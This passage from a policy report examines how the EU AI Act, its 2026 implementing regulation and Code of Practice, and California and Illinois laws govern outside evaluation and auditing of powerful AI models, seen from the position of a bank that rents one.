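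The act requires developers of the most powerful of these models, which it says carry "systemic risk", to evaluate them, including by attacking them as a hostile user would. The act itself lets a developer do this alone. But under Article 92, the Commission can run its own evaluation to investigate systemic risks, or to judge compliance when the developer's information isn't enough, and it can appoint independent experts to do the work. Before requesting access, it may discuss the developer's internal tests and safeguards with the developer.

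The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out how the Commission requests access to a model for an evaluation. It entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The request must specify the means of access, the conditions and the time limit, and may set minimum speeds. Access can include the model's weights, its source code, the machines that host the model and anything the developer's own employees can reach. The developer must also ensure that no technical limits materially impede the evaluation. A private evaluator can only ask for such access, and a bank that allows 50 requests a day can refuse.

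The Commission can require the developer to switch off logging that could record the evaluation, as far as this is necessary to protect it. Private evaluators of closed models cannot protect their test questions this way. But if the developer later disputes a result, it has no record of its own to compare, and both sides depend on what the Commission's experts kept.

The regulation gives developers some protection against this. If the Commission intends to fine a developer, it must send its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The developer also receives the documents mentioned in the findings, with business secrets removed. A small number of outside lawyers and technical experts can see more of the Commission's file without redactions, but may not pass it on to the developer. They are like neutral reviewers of disputed marks, except that they work for the developer.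 The Commission's internal documents stay confidential, and the text does not make clear whether these would include the test questions.

A developer that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If there are signs of a breach and an urgent risk of serious damage, the Commission can order interim measures before it opens proceedings, including keeping a model off the market. A bank that rents a model should therefore have a plan for losing access to it, whatever its own tests found.

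When the Commission appoints an expert, it must judge their independence by considering any ownership, management, staff or resources they share with the developer in question or any other developer, and any contracts with them, over at least the previous 12 months. The expert must declare interests and stay independent throughout the appointment. Developers can object with reasons, and the Commission can dismiss an expert whose independence comes into serious doubt.

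In *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, written for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, Uuk (2026) criticised an earlier draft of the regulation. He compared it with the rules of the EU's medicines agency, which bars experts who worked in the industry within the previous three years, and its food safety authority, which asks for declarations of interests covering five years. He also objected that the draft covered formal contracts but not research funding, free computing power or seats on advisory boards. The draft did not require a declaration of interest, but the final regulation does.

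His sharpest point still applies. The Commission only has to consider an expert's ties, so a recent contract with a developer does not disqualify anyone. But a strict rule would exclude the organisations with the most experience of testing closed models, because they gained it through agreements with the companies that make them. METR, for example, has worked inside both Anthropic and OpenAI this year. Uuk acknowledged the shortage of independent experts and suggested letting people with recent ties to the industry serve only until August 2028. He also suggested banning evaluators from taking jobs with developers for a year after an appointment.

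The act gives companies that build on a general-purpose model, such as the bank, a right to documentation that explains the model's abilities and limits. If the supplier doesn't provide it, the bank can complain to the AI Office. Uuk warned that such customers may stay silent because they depend on the supplier, which could worsen their terms or end the service, so he wanted the rules to keep complainants' identities confidential.

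The bank might not learn what a Commission evaluation found. Uuk noted that the draft did not provide for publishing results, and recommended publishing summaries with trade secrets removed. Even a published finding would concern the model by itself, so it could show the bank a weakness to test for but could not replace a test of the assistant.

### Outside evaluators under the Code of Practice

The AI Act doesn't require developers to hire outside evaluators. Developers can sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models as a way of showing that they comply with the act. Signatories promise to have independent outside evaluators test any model with systemic risk, in addition to testing it themselves.

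A developer can skip the outside test in two cases. The first is when the model is similar to, and at least as safe as, one that has already been through the process. The second is when the developer searched early enough, such as through a public call open for 20 working days, and found no qualified evaluator. A developer that uses the second exception has to allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the model's risks are acceptable.

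This rule is unusually explicit about missing evidence. The developer may go ahead without an outside verdict, but must treat its own results with more caution. If no evaluator was available, or the bank would not open its systems, the bank's supervisor could likewise ask for a higher pass mark in the bank's own test, such as the 388 out of 400 that would show a true rate above 95 per cent.

The weakness is that the developer makes most of these decisions. It runs the search, judges whether candidates are qualified and decides how much caution is enough. The AI Office can question those decisions now that it has enforcement powers, but the code treats the outside evaluation as an input to the developer's own risk assessment. A developer that signs the code must still decide for itself whether to release a model.

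### Verification and audits in American states

In the United States, the laws that come closest to requiring outside testing are state laws for developers of the most powerful AI models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest of these developers to publish a safety framework that explains how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also report how far outside evaluators were involved. The law doesn't require any outside involvement, so a company could comply by reporting none.

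An Illinois law signed in July 2026 requires large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028. Unlike the EU's code, which binds only companies that sign it, the law is mandatory. But an annual audit of a company is not a test of each model. A developer may release several versions between audits, and even an entirely favourable report on its safety practices might not contain any score the bank could use.

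California followed in September 2026 with laws on verification bodies. The value of such a body's approval to a company that pays for it depends largely on the approval's legal effect. It could serve as public information, a condition for doing business with the state or a defence in court. The original 2025 version of an earlier Californian bill, SB 813, would have let developers use certification as a defence against claims that a certified system had injured somebody or damaged property.

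That defence would have come closer than any of the rules above to letting an outside verdict replace a company's own responsibility, although it concerned lawsuits by victims, not supervision. Supporters argue that it gives developers a reason to submit voluntarily to strict outside checks. Critics argue that developers would look for the body most likely to certify them, as banks once shopped for credit ratings, and that the injured person would bear the loss if a certificate was wrong.

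An Illinois audit would not cover a bank that only rents a model. The bank could ask its supplier for the audit report or a summary and give it to the supervisor as evidence about the supplier, though not about the assistant.
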